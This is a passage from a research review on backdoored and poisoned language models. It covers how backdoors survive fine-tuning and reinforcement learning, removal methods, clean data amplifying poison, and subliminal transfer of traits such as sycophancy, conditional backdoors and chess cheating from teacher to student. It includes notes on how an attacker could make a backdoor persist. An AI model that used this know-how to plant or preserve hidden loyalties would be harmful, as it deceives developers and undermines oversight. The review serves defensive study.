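Clean fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, which does not follow from the gate argument alone. Reinforcement learning then barely changed what remained. When Zhan and colleagues put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task instead of a random one, the backdoor's success rate in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With 100 test cases, that could be chance, and they treat the cause as unresolved. They note that Hubinger and colleagues saw a slight rise in one configuration and considered both noise and improved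 ability as explanations.

To explain the losses during fine-tuning, the researchers used the same approximation that Bouaziz and colleagues used to plant a secret. Let L_bd be the loss on the planted behaviour, low when the trigger reliably produces it. Let G_bd be the gradient of that loss, G_cl the gradient of the loss on the developer's clean data, and η the step size. One step of clean training gives

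L_bd(after) ≈ L_bd(before) − η (G_bd · G_cl)

Whether a backdoor survives therefore depends on its initial strength, meaning how low its loss is before the developer starts clean training, and on gradient compatibility, meaning how closely the clean gradient points in the same direction as the backdoor's. In the toy model with separate weights, the product of the two gradients is close to zero and the backdoor stays as it was. With shared weights, clean training reinforces the backdoor if the product is positive and erodes it if the product is negative. Compatibility was negative in all three models in the table, which fits how sharply their backdoors weakened.

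Zhan and colleagues tested this with variants of a backdoored model that differed mainly in either strength or compatibility. Among variants with similar compatibility, the weakest backdoors still worked on 23% of inputs after fine-tuning, and the strongest on up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, survival generally rose with compatibility, though unevenly. The formula describes a single small training step, and gradients change over thousands of steps, so it supports a general tendency but can't predict the result of a particular run. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning. An attacker can deliberately make a backdoor more persistent before releasing a model. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the backdoor's success rate after both stages from 20% to 76%.

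The backdoor would have been easier to notice in the largest model than the experiment suggests, because anyone who compared that model with the original would have seen that something was wrong. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a standard set of software problems before the backdoor was planted and 6.7% afterwards, and the developer's training did not restore its performance.

The table also lacks the pattern Hubinger and colleagues reported, in which planted behaviours survive further training better in larger models. Hu and colleagues did find a strong size effect. With the file-path trigger, the success rate after all training stages was 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% in their three models, from smallest to largest, although each had seen the same amount of poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues found a size effect only for prompt leaking. Bigger models may well retain rare associations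 better, but the evidence for a general rule is thin, and none of the three later studies tested models with more than 30 billion weights.

### Attempts at removal

Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned their 7-billion-parameter model on the same clean data for another 3,100 steps, but the backdoor's success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. Training on that data beyond this point had almost no effect. Switching to clean data the model had not seen lowered the rate to 2%. That run was also longer and used failed repairs instead of successful ones, so the data's novelty may not fully explain the drop. Still, the result suggests that a model stops changing once it has fitted a dataset, and that the backdoor then stops weakening.

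Other researchers have designed training to remove backdoors whose triggers they do not know. In the method from *Backdoor Collapse* (2026), the developer first adds backdoors with known triggers, which draws the internal representations of known and unknown backdoors together, and then fine-tunes the model to give normal answers again. The average success rate of the original attacks fell to 4.41%, and performance on legitimate tasks stayed within 0.5% of its previous level. *Lethe* trains a clean model on a small dataset and merges its weights with those of the suspect model to dilute the backdoor. It also adds relevant, harmless information to the prompt.

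*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) proposed a third method, which resets selected parts of the model and retrains only those. It selected the parts by comparing the weights of clean and poisoned models. A developer who has only the suspect model can't make this comparison and would have to assume that the same parts matter in that model. The paper also found that several triggers can coexist in one model and reinforce each other, so a defender who finds one trigger should not assume it is the only one.

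These results are encouraging for defence against the usual backdoors, in which a trigger leads to a recognisable output. It is less clear whether the methods would work on a loyalty, because a loyal model may use different means each time and the unwanted output has no fixed form to train against. Even a low residual rate can help an attacker who can try repeatedly. With a 4.41% chance per attempt, an attacker would succeed at least once in 50 attempts about 90% of the time, if the attempts are independent.

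Verifying that retraining has removed a backdoor is even harder. The researchers could measure how much of a backdoor remained because they had planted it and knew its trigger. A developer who retrains a suspect model doesn't know the trigger, so they can't measure what remains.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In the experiments above, clean training came after planting. Developers may also mix clean data with poisoned data in the same round of training. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases in which adding clean data makes the backdoor far stronger, although the count rule from the poisoning experiments implies that it has little effect either way.

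One experiment builds on work by Betley and colleagues, who gave a model a 19th-century persona by training it on outdated bird names. Clarke and colleagues put a particular user name before each request that was answered with an outdated bird name. After training on 600 such examples, Qwen3-8B took on the persona in 8.1% of its answers to unrelated questions containing that user name. Clarke and colleagues then added 20,000 examples in which users with other names asked for a bird and received a modern name. The rate for the original user name rose to 71.9%, while the persona remained rare for other users.

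Poisoned examples with no visible connection to the planted behaviour showed the same pattern. The researchers used lists of numbers from a teacher model instructed to answer in German, again tied to one user name. A student trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, it answered that user in German 72% of the time and never used German with anyone else. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists led to German in at most 4% of answers.

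Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (naming a bird) and the trigger (the user name) always occur together, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with the unusual answers. Suppose the model adds up a contribution from each, and that the task is the more prominent feature, with a value of 3 against 1 for the trigger. The numbers are only an illustration. The model must satisfy

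3w₁ + w₂ = 1

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on task and trigger, and 1 stands for the planted trait. Training tends to favour small weights. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1, so the task accounts for 0.9 of the trait and the trigger for 0.1. On an unrelated question from the same user, only the trigger is present, and the trait hardly shows. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the trait, which adds the condition 3w₁ = 0. Now w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, and the trigger alone produces the trait in full.

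The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones in task and format. Unrelated instruction data weakened the backdoor but did not fully remove it, and the backdoor needed a minimum number of poisoned examples however much clean data there was. All the language models were small and trained with LoRA. Within those limits, the finding changes what to expect from diluting personas and other inductive backdoors with clean data. Ordinary answers are evidence against the persona in general, but those that closely resemble the poisoned examples are also evidence that the persona is tied to the trigger.

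A developer could therefore train a model on a suspicious dataset alone, find no backdoor, and then create one by mixing the dataset with good data. Adversarial training may work in a similar way, since prompts that nearly match the trigger also teach the model what the trigger is not.

### Which traits reinforcement learning spreads

Because a model in reinforcement learning trains on its own answers, a trait can spread only if it appears in them. Suppose a model shows a trait with probability p, and that answers with the trait earn an average reward R₁ and answers without it R₀. The expected reward is pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀. If an adjustable quantity s sets the probability through p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), the gradient of the expected reward is

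p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

The factor p determines whether reward can affect a trait at all. When the trigger never comes up in training, p is practically zero, so the size of the reward makes no difference. This agrees with the flat results that Zhan and colleagues obtained. If the trait does show during training, the sign of R₁ − R₀ determines whether it spreads or dies out.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), published on 3 December, gives a much fuller account. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and was checked across different training pipelines and models. The aim is to identify the pressures that spread misaligned traits, so that developers can act on the cause. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, examines one possible pressure, the variety of the training. It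 leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes models more likely to develop reward-seeking, which means reasoning about how to obtain reward as such. Training on chess doesn't reinforce a habit that helps only with spreadsheets, but working out what the grader rewards helps with both. In the toy model, enough variety could make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even when it was very rare at the start.

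Experiments on real models have given conflicting results so far. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that reward-seeking can increase during reinforcement learning. They took checkpoints from successive stages of a run, taught each one that its grader and some other authority favoured different things, and observed which it followed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication on the open model Olmo 3, did not reproduce the effect.

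A reward-seeking model will serve whoever does the grading, so reward-seeking is not a loyalty. By the same reasoning, varied training would spread a planted loyalty only if serving the principal earned extra reward in many different environments, which ordinary tasks give no reason to expect. A loyalty that openly reduced the model's reward would tend to disappear. If a loyalty stayed inactive during training, or acted without affecting the score, training would not directly strengthen or weaken it.

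## What a student picks up from a teacher built on the same model

A planted behaviour can outlast its original model only by passing to another, most likely one trained on the first model's outputs. A developer would presumably remove outputs that openly show the behaviour, so it would have to pass through outputs that don't mention it. Most experiments testing whether this can happen use a teacher and student built on the same base model, which makes transfer much stronger.

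### The basic experiment

Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in July 2025, and most later studies follow their design. The version in Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, has five steps:

1. The researchers give a model a standing instruction to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. They show the teacher a few numbers, such as 192, 437 and 362, and ask it to continue the list. It might write 654, 823, 571.
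3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They take a fresh copy of the original model, without the instruction, and fine-tune it on the remaining lists. This copy is the student.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 20 times each, and count how often it names the owl.

Training a student on lists of numbers can change its stated preferences, whatever the teacher prefers. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on number lists from teachers with 30 different favourite colours. Early in training, 29 of the 30 students had become less likely to answer "blue", the original model's usual choice. To isolate the effect of the teacher's trait, researchers therefore need to compare the student with a control student trained in the same way on data from a teacher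 without the preference.

Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference passed to the student, and that traits could also pass through computer code and written reasoning. But with the open model Qwen2.5-7B, a teacher's preference for kangaroos or leopards had no effect on the student. Feng and colleagues later transferred the kangaroo preference by adjusting the training, but the leopard preference still did not pass reliably.

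How much a student picks up depends heavily on the training method. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student trained with the smallest possible LoRA addition named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning did work with 500,000 lists. Asking students for their favourite animal can miss part of the effect. Many answered "Qwen", the model's own name, but mentioned their teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions.

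### How much data misalignment needs

Cloud and colleagues also found that a malicious persona could pass from teacher to student in this way. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) tested how much data it takes to pass on sycophancy, here the habit of agreeing with a user's false statements. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and trained a teacher that was sycophantic more than 90% of the time. Each student started as a copy of GPT-2 that they had trained to correct users. They fine-tuned the students on 100 to 8,000 number lists from the teacher, and control students on lists from the original GPT-2.

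Sycophancy jumped by more than 50 percentage points, to around 94%, at about 250 lists and stayed near that level with more data. Vir and Bhatnagar describe this as a sharp threshold. On a custom test, the students also became less truthful, helpful and consistent than the controls, especially beyond 500 lists. Results on public benchmarks were less clear because the control students got worse too. All the models lost about 25% in reasoning, so the fine-tuning itself caused much of the decline.

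The figure of 250 lists is unlikely to hold generally. In later experiments on larger models, students usually needed 10,000 lists or more and still did not match their teachers. The measurement behind the figure was also crude, because a small text-comparison model scored the answers by their similarity to reference answers.

Feng and colleagues found that the amount of data needed depends on the trait and the training method. With full fine-tuning, a preference for dogs passed to the student only with a million lists. The number of different lists mattered more than the amount of training: students with large LoRA additions acquired less of the cat preference from 10,000 lists repeated 40 times than from 25,800 lists seen twice. In experiments on misalignment, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the teacher determined the direction of the student's change,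 and the data determined its size.

### Skills, backdoors and cheating

A one-line instruction can make a model express a love of owls, so the basic experiment shows little about complex traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested four traits that are harder to produce. They were interested in secret loyalties and other forms of misalignment, but chose artificial stand-ins they could measure reliably.

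| Trait | Training data for the student | Labels | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a random neural network (R²) | Word lists and everyday answers | Soft | 0.92 | 0.38 | Linear fit: 0.27 |
| Counting letters correctly | Everyday answers | Hard | 95.2% | 59.8% | Before training: 27.3%; control student: 26.6% |
| Answering in French after a female name | Number lists | Soft | 95.5% | 23.5% | After a male name: 0.0% |
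| Cheating at chess | Number lists | Soft | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | Before training: 10.9%; control students: at most 7.3% |

The first task tests whether a student can learn a skill it could not have learned before. The researchers built a tiny neural network with 420 random weights, which turns four whole numbers into four others. Because the weights are random, no pretraining text could have described it. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn to predict the network's outputs. The teacher then continued word lists and answered everyday instructions, and the researchers removed anything containing digits or words related to the task.

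They scored the predictions with

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the correct output, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average output. A perfect predictor scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. A linear formula fitted to the examples scored 0.27, so a student that scored 0.38 had apparently learned some of the network's more complicated structure.

That conclusion is supported by only one network out of three. The students for the other two scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear fits for their networks. There is stronger evidence that all three students learned something about the task. They did better than guessing the average and almost always answered with four whole numbers, whereas the original model did so in only 0.1% of cases.

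The original model could already count letters, but only weakly. In the first version of this experiment, the student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%. Restricting LoRA to the attention layers in both teacher and student raised the student's accuracy to 59.8%. When the count was above ten, a range the teacher's training had not covered, this student got 11.1% of questions right, compared with 0.1% for the original model.

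Dubiński and colleagues tested whether simple interventions could produce the same skills. The best instruction they tried raised letter counting to only 29.8%, and no prompt came close to the student on the random network. They also trained a steering vector, a direction added to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. On the random network, the vector matched the student for ordinary inputs, with an R² of 0.39. For inputs halfway between whole numbers, its R² fell to 0.11, while the student's was 0.29. The student had therefore learned something more general than this single fixed shift.

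Of the four experiments, the French one is closest to a backdoor in a narrow loyalty, because the student has to learn both a behaviour and the condition for it. The number lists contained no names and no French, but the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name, averaged over three runs, and on 20.2% when the female name had not appeared in the teacher's training. They never did so when the prompt had a male name or no name. So a model can pass on a conditional behaviour through data that contains neither the behaviour nor its condition.

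For the chess experiment, the researchers used a steering vector to make the teacher cheat. The model plays against a chess program that it can beat only by tampering with the game, such as by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%. To check whether training on numbers in itself made models behave worse, the researchers also trained control students on lists from the unsteered model and from models steered in random directions. These students cheated no more often than the original model. Each student's rate comes from only 64 games, but the three students of the cheating teacher tried to cheat at similar rates, between 50.0% and 62.5%.

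### Soft labels and sensitivity to the setup

Three of the four main results used soft labels, meaning that the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position in the text. Filtering only the sampled text would miss information in these probabilities, so the researchers also removed task-related tokens from the soft labels.

The random-network result depended on soft labels. With hard labels, the student scored an R² of 0.00, although it still learned to answer with four whole numbers. The French backdoor also passed to the student with hard labels, but the researchers had to increase the data from about 90,000 lists to 4.5 million. The student began answering in French only after about 3.4 million examples. The rate peaked at 17.0% of prompts with a female name and ended at 8.5%. That run also used a different kind of teacher and different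 LoRA settings, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. The researchers did not report a hard-label version of the chess experiment.

The backdoor was fragile in other ways. Its rate varied across the three runs, at 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8%. When the researchers applied LoRA throughout the model instead of only in the attention layers, the rate never exceeded 1% at the same rank and reached 3.5% at rank 1. When Feng and colleagues repeated two of the experiments with full fine-tuning, the students' gain in letter-counting accuracy over the controls was about half that of the LoRA students, and they did not acquire the backdoor.

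In an independent study, *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper contrast between hard and soft labels. They trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, then trained four students on either number lists or answers to ordinary instructions.

| Training data | Hard labels: refusals with the trigger | Soft labels: refusals with the trigger |
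|---|---|---|
| Number lists | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| Answers to ordinary instructions | 1.1% | 57.5% |

These are averages over the four students. The original models refused 0.75% of the time, so hard labels transferred practically nothing. With soft labels, the most affected student refused 85.5% of the time. The trigger in these runs combined common words that also occurred separately in the instruction data, which may have helped the backdoor transfer to the students.

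The toy model of a backdoor as a gate may explain why hard labels work so poorly. Without the trigger, the gate is nearly closed, which protects the backdoor from retraining but also leaves very little for a student to copy. Such small traces show up in sampled text only over a very large number of examples.

Broader traits do not have this problem. Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers on school-level science questions and had them write number lists. With hard labels, a student of one of these teachers scored 56.3% on new questions from the same benchmark, compared with 47.4% for a student whose teacher lacked that training. On a harder science test, the difference was only 1.5 percentage points, or three questions out of 198.

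### Passing a trait through scores alone

A model can also influence another by grading it. In reinforcement learning, developers often use one model as a judge to score another's answers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether the scores alone can pass a trait to the student. The students, models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the same base model that had been given a liking for one animal. It scored each list by the log probability it gave that list.

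The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compares eight attempts at the same prompt. It turns each score r into an advantage

A = (r − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the average score in the group and σ the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The student therefore learns only from its own writing and from how the judge ranked it.

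Each run had a counterpart whose judge liked a different animal. Suppose the two animals are a sloth and a lemur. Let B be the average log probability the student gives "sloth" as its favourite, minus that for "lemur". The researchers measured transfer as

S = ½ (ΔB₁ − ΔB₂)

where ΔB₁ is the change in B under the judge that likes sloths and ΔB₂ the change under the judge that likes lemurs. This removes any change that both judges cause.

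Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of student, type of judge, kind of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because the student wrote too few valid lists. They found transfer in 17 of the remaining 46 at a false-discovery rate of 5%, and in one more just above that limit. The scores carried a statistical trace of the animal. Judges of invented words gave higher scores to letters from the animal's name, and judges of numbers gave higher scores to larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal. When the researchers removed the difference between the two judges' scores and kept only what the scores had in common, the transfer disappeared.

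The effects were very small. The largest value of S was 0.082, which means the ratio of the two animals' probabilities differed by a factor of about 1.18 between the paired runs. The animals students actually named shifted in only two combinations, by less than one percentage point. With this many tests, even the clearer shift could be due to chance.

The researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, or when it had 8 billion weights, even if it came from the student's own family. These judges' scores still showed a detectable preference, but for different lists, which did not push the student towards the animal. With effects this small, a weak transfer could have gone unnoticed.

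Kim and Choi then replaced the animal preferences with a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers. At the end of training, they found transfer in six of twelve combinations, but in two of them the student had moved away from the judge's preference. The students' implied choices about their own manner moved by at most about one percentage point. A developer who uses a disloyal model only as a judge is therefore not entirely safe, but these experiments give little reason to expect a strong effect. In practice, many judges also grade answers against written criteria instead of giving a log probability, and a grade may carry less information.

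### From numbers to pictures

Traits can also pass between text and images. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) trained a teacher to choose pictures of one animal, and a control teacher to choose that animal only half the time. They then had both teachers count coloured shapes in images and write numbers from a range that depended on the count. For four shapes, for example, the numbers had to be between 25 and 49. The researchers kept only images for which both teachers had followed the rules, so the students' datasets differed only in which numbers the teachers had written.

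When the students later chose among pictures of six animals, those trained on the first teacher's numbers picked that teacher's preferred animal more often than the control students did, by up to about 10 percentage points. Preferences for facial features, such as beards or glasses, could also pass from teacher to student. The strength of the effect varied with the model, the preference and the way the teacher generated its numbers.

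Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* that training on text alone can change how a model processes images. They trained students on ordinary number lists, then examined their internal representations of unrelated pictures. In 53 of 56 students, these had moved towards the representations of pictures of the teacher's favourite thing. For animals and colours, the average shift was about 5% of the distance between the representations of pictures of that thing and those of others in its category.

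The researchers then used the students as the part of an image generator that reads the prompt. When the prompt asked for a favourite cute creature, the generator drew cats 8.9 percentage points more often with a student whose teacher preferred cats. Students whose teachers preferred a colour or an art style had almost no such effect on the images, although their internal representations had also shifted. A model can therefore have a trait that doesn't appear in a particular kind of output.

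### The wrong trait, or the topic without the attitude

Most experiments check only whether the student acquired the teacher's own trait. Zhao and Zhong measured what else changed by building a table with a row for each teacher's trait z and a column for each possible answer z′. Each entry is

T(z, z′) = average of log [p_after(z′) / p_before(z′)]

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the student gives the answer before and after training, and the average is over ten questions about favourites. The diagonal of the table shows how far each student moved towards its own teacher's trait.

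The researchers compared students' gains across 30 conditions, which differed in the model, the kind of data, the training method and the category of trait. Each condition covered 30 traits, giving 900 cases. In 678 of them (75.3%), the student gained more in some other trait than in the teacher's own. In 508 of those, at least one of the traits that gained more belonged to the same group as the teacher's, such as the same family of colours. For example, when the teacher had a preference for vermilion, the natural logarithm of the student's probability rose by 10.89 for red, 6.21 for scarlet and only 0.16 for vermilion. The probability of red therefore rose by a factor of more than 50,000, and that of vermilion by a factor of about 1.2. The red shades gained about equally early in training, and red and scarlet pulled ahead later.

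A student may also pick up what its teacher feels strongly about, but not whether the teacher loves or hates it. Amjith and colleagues trained some students on number lists from a teacher that hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named cats in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. For owls and the colour crimson, it did matter whether the teacher loved or hated them. Students of a teacher that hated crimson named it as their favourite colour 3% of the time, compared with 65% for students of a teacher that loved it. Kim and Choi saw a similar pattern with a judge's scores. In three of six settings, scores from a judge told to hate an animal still moved the student towards that animal.

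A secret loyalty might not pass accurately from teacher to student. If a teacher secretly favours Halden Freight, the invented shipping company used earlier, its student might come to favour a better-known shipping company, or mention Halden more often without being more favourable to it. An attacker who needs the loyalty to serve a particular principal therefore could not assume that the student would favour the same company, or that the preference would keep its direction. However, the evidence comes from preferences created by a short instruction, and a loyalty trained deeply into the teacher might pass more precisely.

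### How close these traits come to a loyalty

A secret loyalty combines a preference for one actor, a condition for acting on it, and the ability to choose suitable actions. These experiments tested those parts separately. The chess experiment comes closest to testing the last, because a student has to find a way to cheat over many steps. But the original model already cheated in 10.9% of games, so the number lists may have strengthened an existing tendency. The French backdoor was new to the students, but it required only one fixed response. None of the four experiments in *Beyond Owls* tested whether a student would look for opportunities to help a particular actor.

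The losses would also matter to an attacker who wanted a loyalty to last for several generations of models. The students of the French-speaking teachers kept about a quarter of the behaviour. If the next generation kept the same fraction of what remained, the rate would fall to about 6%. Dubiński and colleagues did not train a second generation, so this figure is only an illustration. They present their results as proof that complex traits can pass from teacher to student, but leave open how often this happens in commercial training. Commercial datasets are larger and more varied, and may contain text related to the trait, which could make transfer stronger.

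*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) studies teachers whose hidden behaviour is closer to a loyalty, including one with a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The students learned about their teachers' hidden tendencies even from data without open examples of them. They also disclosed these tendencies more readily than the teachers did, which suggests that the secrecy passed on less easily than the tendencies.

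## Theory and internal measurements: why unrelated data can carry a trait

The number lists generated by a teacher model that prefers owls contain nothing about owls, so the student's new preference must be explained by how the two models are built and trained. Alongside their experiments, Cloud and colleagues published a theorem that traces the effect to the starting weights that teacher and student share.

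### The shared starting point

Let θ₀ be those starting weights. Training gives the teacher a trait by moving its weights a small distance ε in some direction D, to θ₀ + εD. The student, still at θ₀, then trains to imitate the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs.

For a change this small, the outputs respond in proportion. The Jacobian J lists how strongly each output responds to each weight, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about εJD. The loss is lowest when the student's outputs match the teacher's. Near that point, the slope of the loss is the remaining difference multiplied by the curvature of the loss, a matrix H. The loss can't curve downwards at its lowest point, so H is positive semidefinite, meaning vᵀHv is never negative for any vector v.

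Multiplying by Jᵀ converts a slope in the outputs into a slope in the weights. One step of gradient descent with step size η therefore changes the student's weights by

Δ = ηε JᵀHJD

The student moves towards the teacher if this change has a positive inner product with D:

D · Δ = ηε (JD)ᵀH(JD) ≥ 0

The right-hand side has the form vᵀHv, with v = JD, so it can't be negative. Different inputs change J and H but can't make it negative, so the argument applies equally to number lists, computer code and random noise. If the inner product is zero, then HJD is zero and the student doesn't move. This happens when the teacher's new weights make no difference to its outputs on those inputs.

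Moving towards the teacher strengthens the trait if D came from a small step of gradient descent on the trait. D is then the direction in which the trait grows fastest, so a small movement with a positive component along D increases it.

The argument also covers hard labels, but only on average. If the teacher samples text from its full probabilities, the average gradient over everything it might write equals the soft-label gradient. A single sample gives a very noisy estimate of that average, so hard labels need more data.

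A model with two weights, a and b, illustrates the arithmetic. Both weights start at 0, and the model's preference for owls is 3a + b. This grows fastest in the direction D = (3, 1), so training the teacher with ε = 0.1 moves its weights to (0.3, 0.1). The student then takes one training step with η = 0.1 to match the teacher on a single output unrelated to owls. Its loss is half the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. The table shows the results for four versions of that output.

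| Output the student imitates | Teacher's value | Student's weights after one step | Change in liking for owls |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + 2b | 0.5 | (0.05, 0.10) | +0.25 |
| a − 2b | 0.1 | (0.01, −0.02) | +0.01 |
| −a − 2b | −0.5 | (0.05, 0.10) | +0.25 |
| a − 3b | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The student's liking for owls never falls, but how much it rises depends on how much of the teacher's change shows in the output. Training the student until its output matches the teacher's perfectly doesn't necessarily transfer the whole trait. If the output is a + 2b, the student would stop at (0.1, 0.2) with a liking of 0.5, half the teacher's 1.0.

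The guarantee doesn't cover the teacher's other traits. Suppose the model's liking for puns is 3a − 2b. The teacher's training on owls raised this by 0.7 as a side effect, but the student's first step on a + 2b lowers it by 0.05. A student can therefore move towards its teacher overall while moving away from it on a particular trait. Something similar may explain Zhao and Zhong's finding that students often gain more in a neighbouring trait than in the teacher's own.

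A shared starting point and small steps are sufficient for this kind of transfer, but the theorem doesn't show that they are necessary. A trait could also pass through readable cues, for instance. If the student starts from different weights, the difference between the two models' outputs is no longer εJD, and the algebra doesn't determine whether training moves the student towards the teacher or away from it.

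### From one step to a whole training run

Real training takes many steps, and the student leaves θ₀ after the first. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the alignment lasts. They used a small experiment designed by Cloud and colleagues, in which a network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no task. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits, which also changes its extra outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial random weights and learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, students still classified 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

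At each step, the researchers compared the gradient for imitating the teacher with the gradient for classifying digits. The two were positively aligned on 78% of steps, but their average cosine was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. When the researchers removed the shared component wherever it was positive, accuracy fell to 10%, although the students still matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before. This small alignment therefore seems to transfer the skill. However, the test was somewhat biased because it kept the steps that made classification worse, and so partly trained the students against the skill.

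The same researchers tested a proposed defence that holds the student's outputs close to the original model's early in training. It reduced the alignment at first, but the students later caught up and reached 49%.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) works out the algebra for this kind of network in more detail. To a first approximation, the change in the student's digit scores is MMᵀ multiplied by the change that would most reduce the teacher's error. The matrix M describes how the digit outputs and the extra outputs are connected through their shared layers. Like H, MMᵀ is positive semidefinite, so the student's scores can't move against the error-reducing change overall. The number of extra outputs limits the rank of M and therefore how much can pass to the student. Random noise works better than real images because it activates the shared layers more evenly. Over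 many steps, the student and teacher move to different weights, so the two factors in the product are no longer exact transposes of each other. The product still has a positive semidefinite part, but it also has other terms whose sign isn't guaranteed.

How far the teacher's weights move from their starting values also affects how well the student does. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that students of the digit network at first did better as this distance grew, because the teacher had more skill to pass on. Beyond some distance they did worse, as the small-change approximation broke down.

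Zhang and Chen also studied a case closer to ordinary distillation, with no extra outputs. They trained a network on both digits and pictures of clothing, then poisoned the teacher so that it confused trousers with sandals. The student imitated only the teacher's answers about digits. To predict the result, they calculated

χ = (g · D_vis) / (g · D)

where D is the change that poisoning made to the teacher's weights, D_vis the part of it that a student could reconstruct from the digit outputs, and g the direction in the weights that causes the confusion. In the two-weight example, χ is 0.5 for the output a + 2b. In a small, simple network, χ was about 0.11, and the student confused the two kinds of clothing 41% as often as the teacher. In two image-recognition networks, both χ and the transfer were practically zero. Transfer also weakened as the simple network grew wider. A simulated quantum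 network, which mixes all its information together, had a χ of about 0.73 and passed on 95% of the confusion.

These networks are far smaller than any language model and have a different design, so the numbers don't carry over. The results still show that a shared starting point does little to help an attacker if the outputs the student imitates barely reflect the trait.

### Which tokens carry the signal

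In a language model, the teacher's change has to show up in the tokens it writes. One early proposal was that some numbers are tied to particular animals inside the model. Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, call such pairs entangled tokens. A language model scores each possible next token v by an inner product u_v · h, where h is its final internal activation and u_v is a fixed vector for that token. If training makes "087" more likely by moving h a distance δ along the vector for "087", the score of "owl" changes by

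δ (u_owl · u_087)

This would be zero for every such pair if all the token vectors were at right angles to each other. But h has only a few thousand entries and the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so some vectors must overlap. On this account, a teacher model that favours owls writes slightly more of the numbers entangled with "owl", and a student that learns to write those numbers also becomes more likely to say "owl".

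Zur and colleagues found supporting evidence without training a model. When they told Qwen2.5-7B to love a number entangled with cats, the probability of it naming the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, and some of the preferences they failed to produce had also failed to pass in the original training experiments. For most animals, the entangled numbers appeared more often in the lists Cloud and colleagues had used for that animal than in their other lists.

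But entanglement can't be the whole explanation. Entangled numbers usually have low probabilities, so Zur and colleagues stopped the teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5%. Students of an owl-loving teacher then named owls about 28% of the time, down from 60%, which is still a substantial effect.

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, looked instead for divergence tokens, which are the points in the text where the teacher's preference changes the most likely next token. For example, after "285, 574", a cat-loving teacher would most likely continue with 384 and an owl-loving teacher with 391. These tokens made up about 5–18% of the data. Students trained only on divergence tokens still acquired the preference, while students trained only on the other tokens acquired little or none of it.

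Schrodi and colleagues also found that transfer needs neither general entanglement between tokens nor leakage through rare tokens that slip in through random sampling. They tested for leakage by having the teacher always write its most likely token, which removes those rare tokens. Training a single early layer of the student was enough for the preference to pass. Rewording the prompts, or mixing lists from different models with the same preference, usually suppressed the transfer.

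The signal's concentration in divergence tokens is not very surprising, because where all the teachers would write the same token, training pushes every student in much the same direction, whatever its teacher prefers. The result shows where the signal is, but not why learning to write 384 instead of 391 should make a model prefer cats.

### Selecting a signal from existing data

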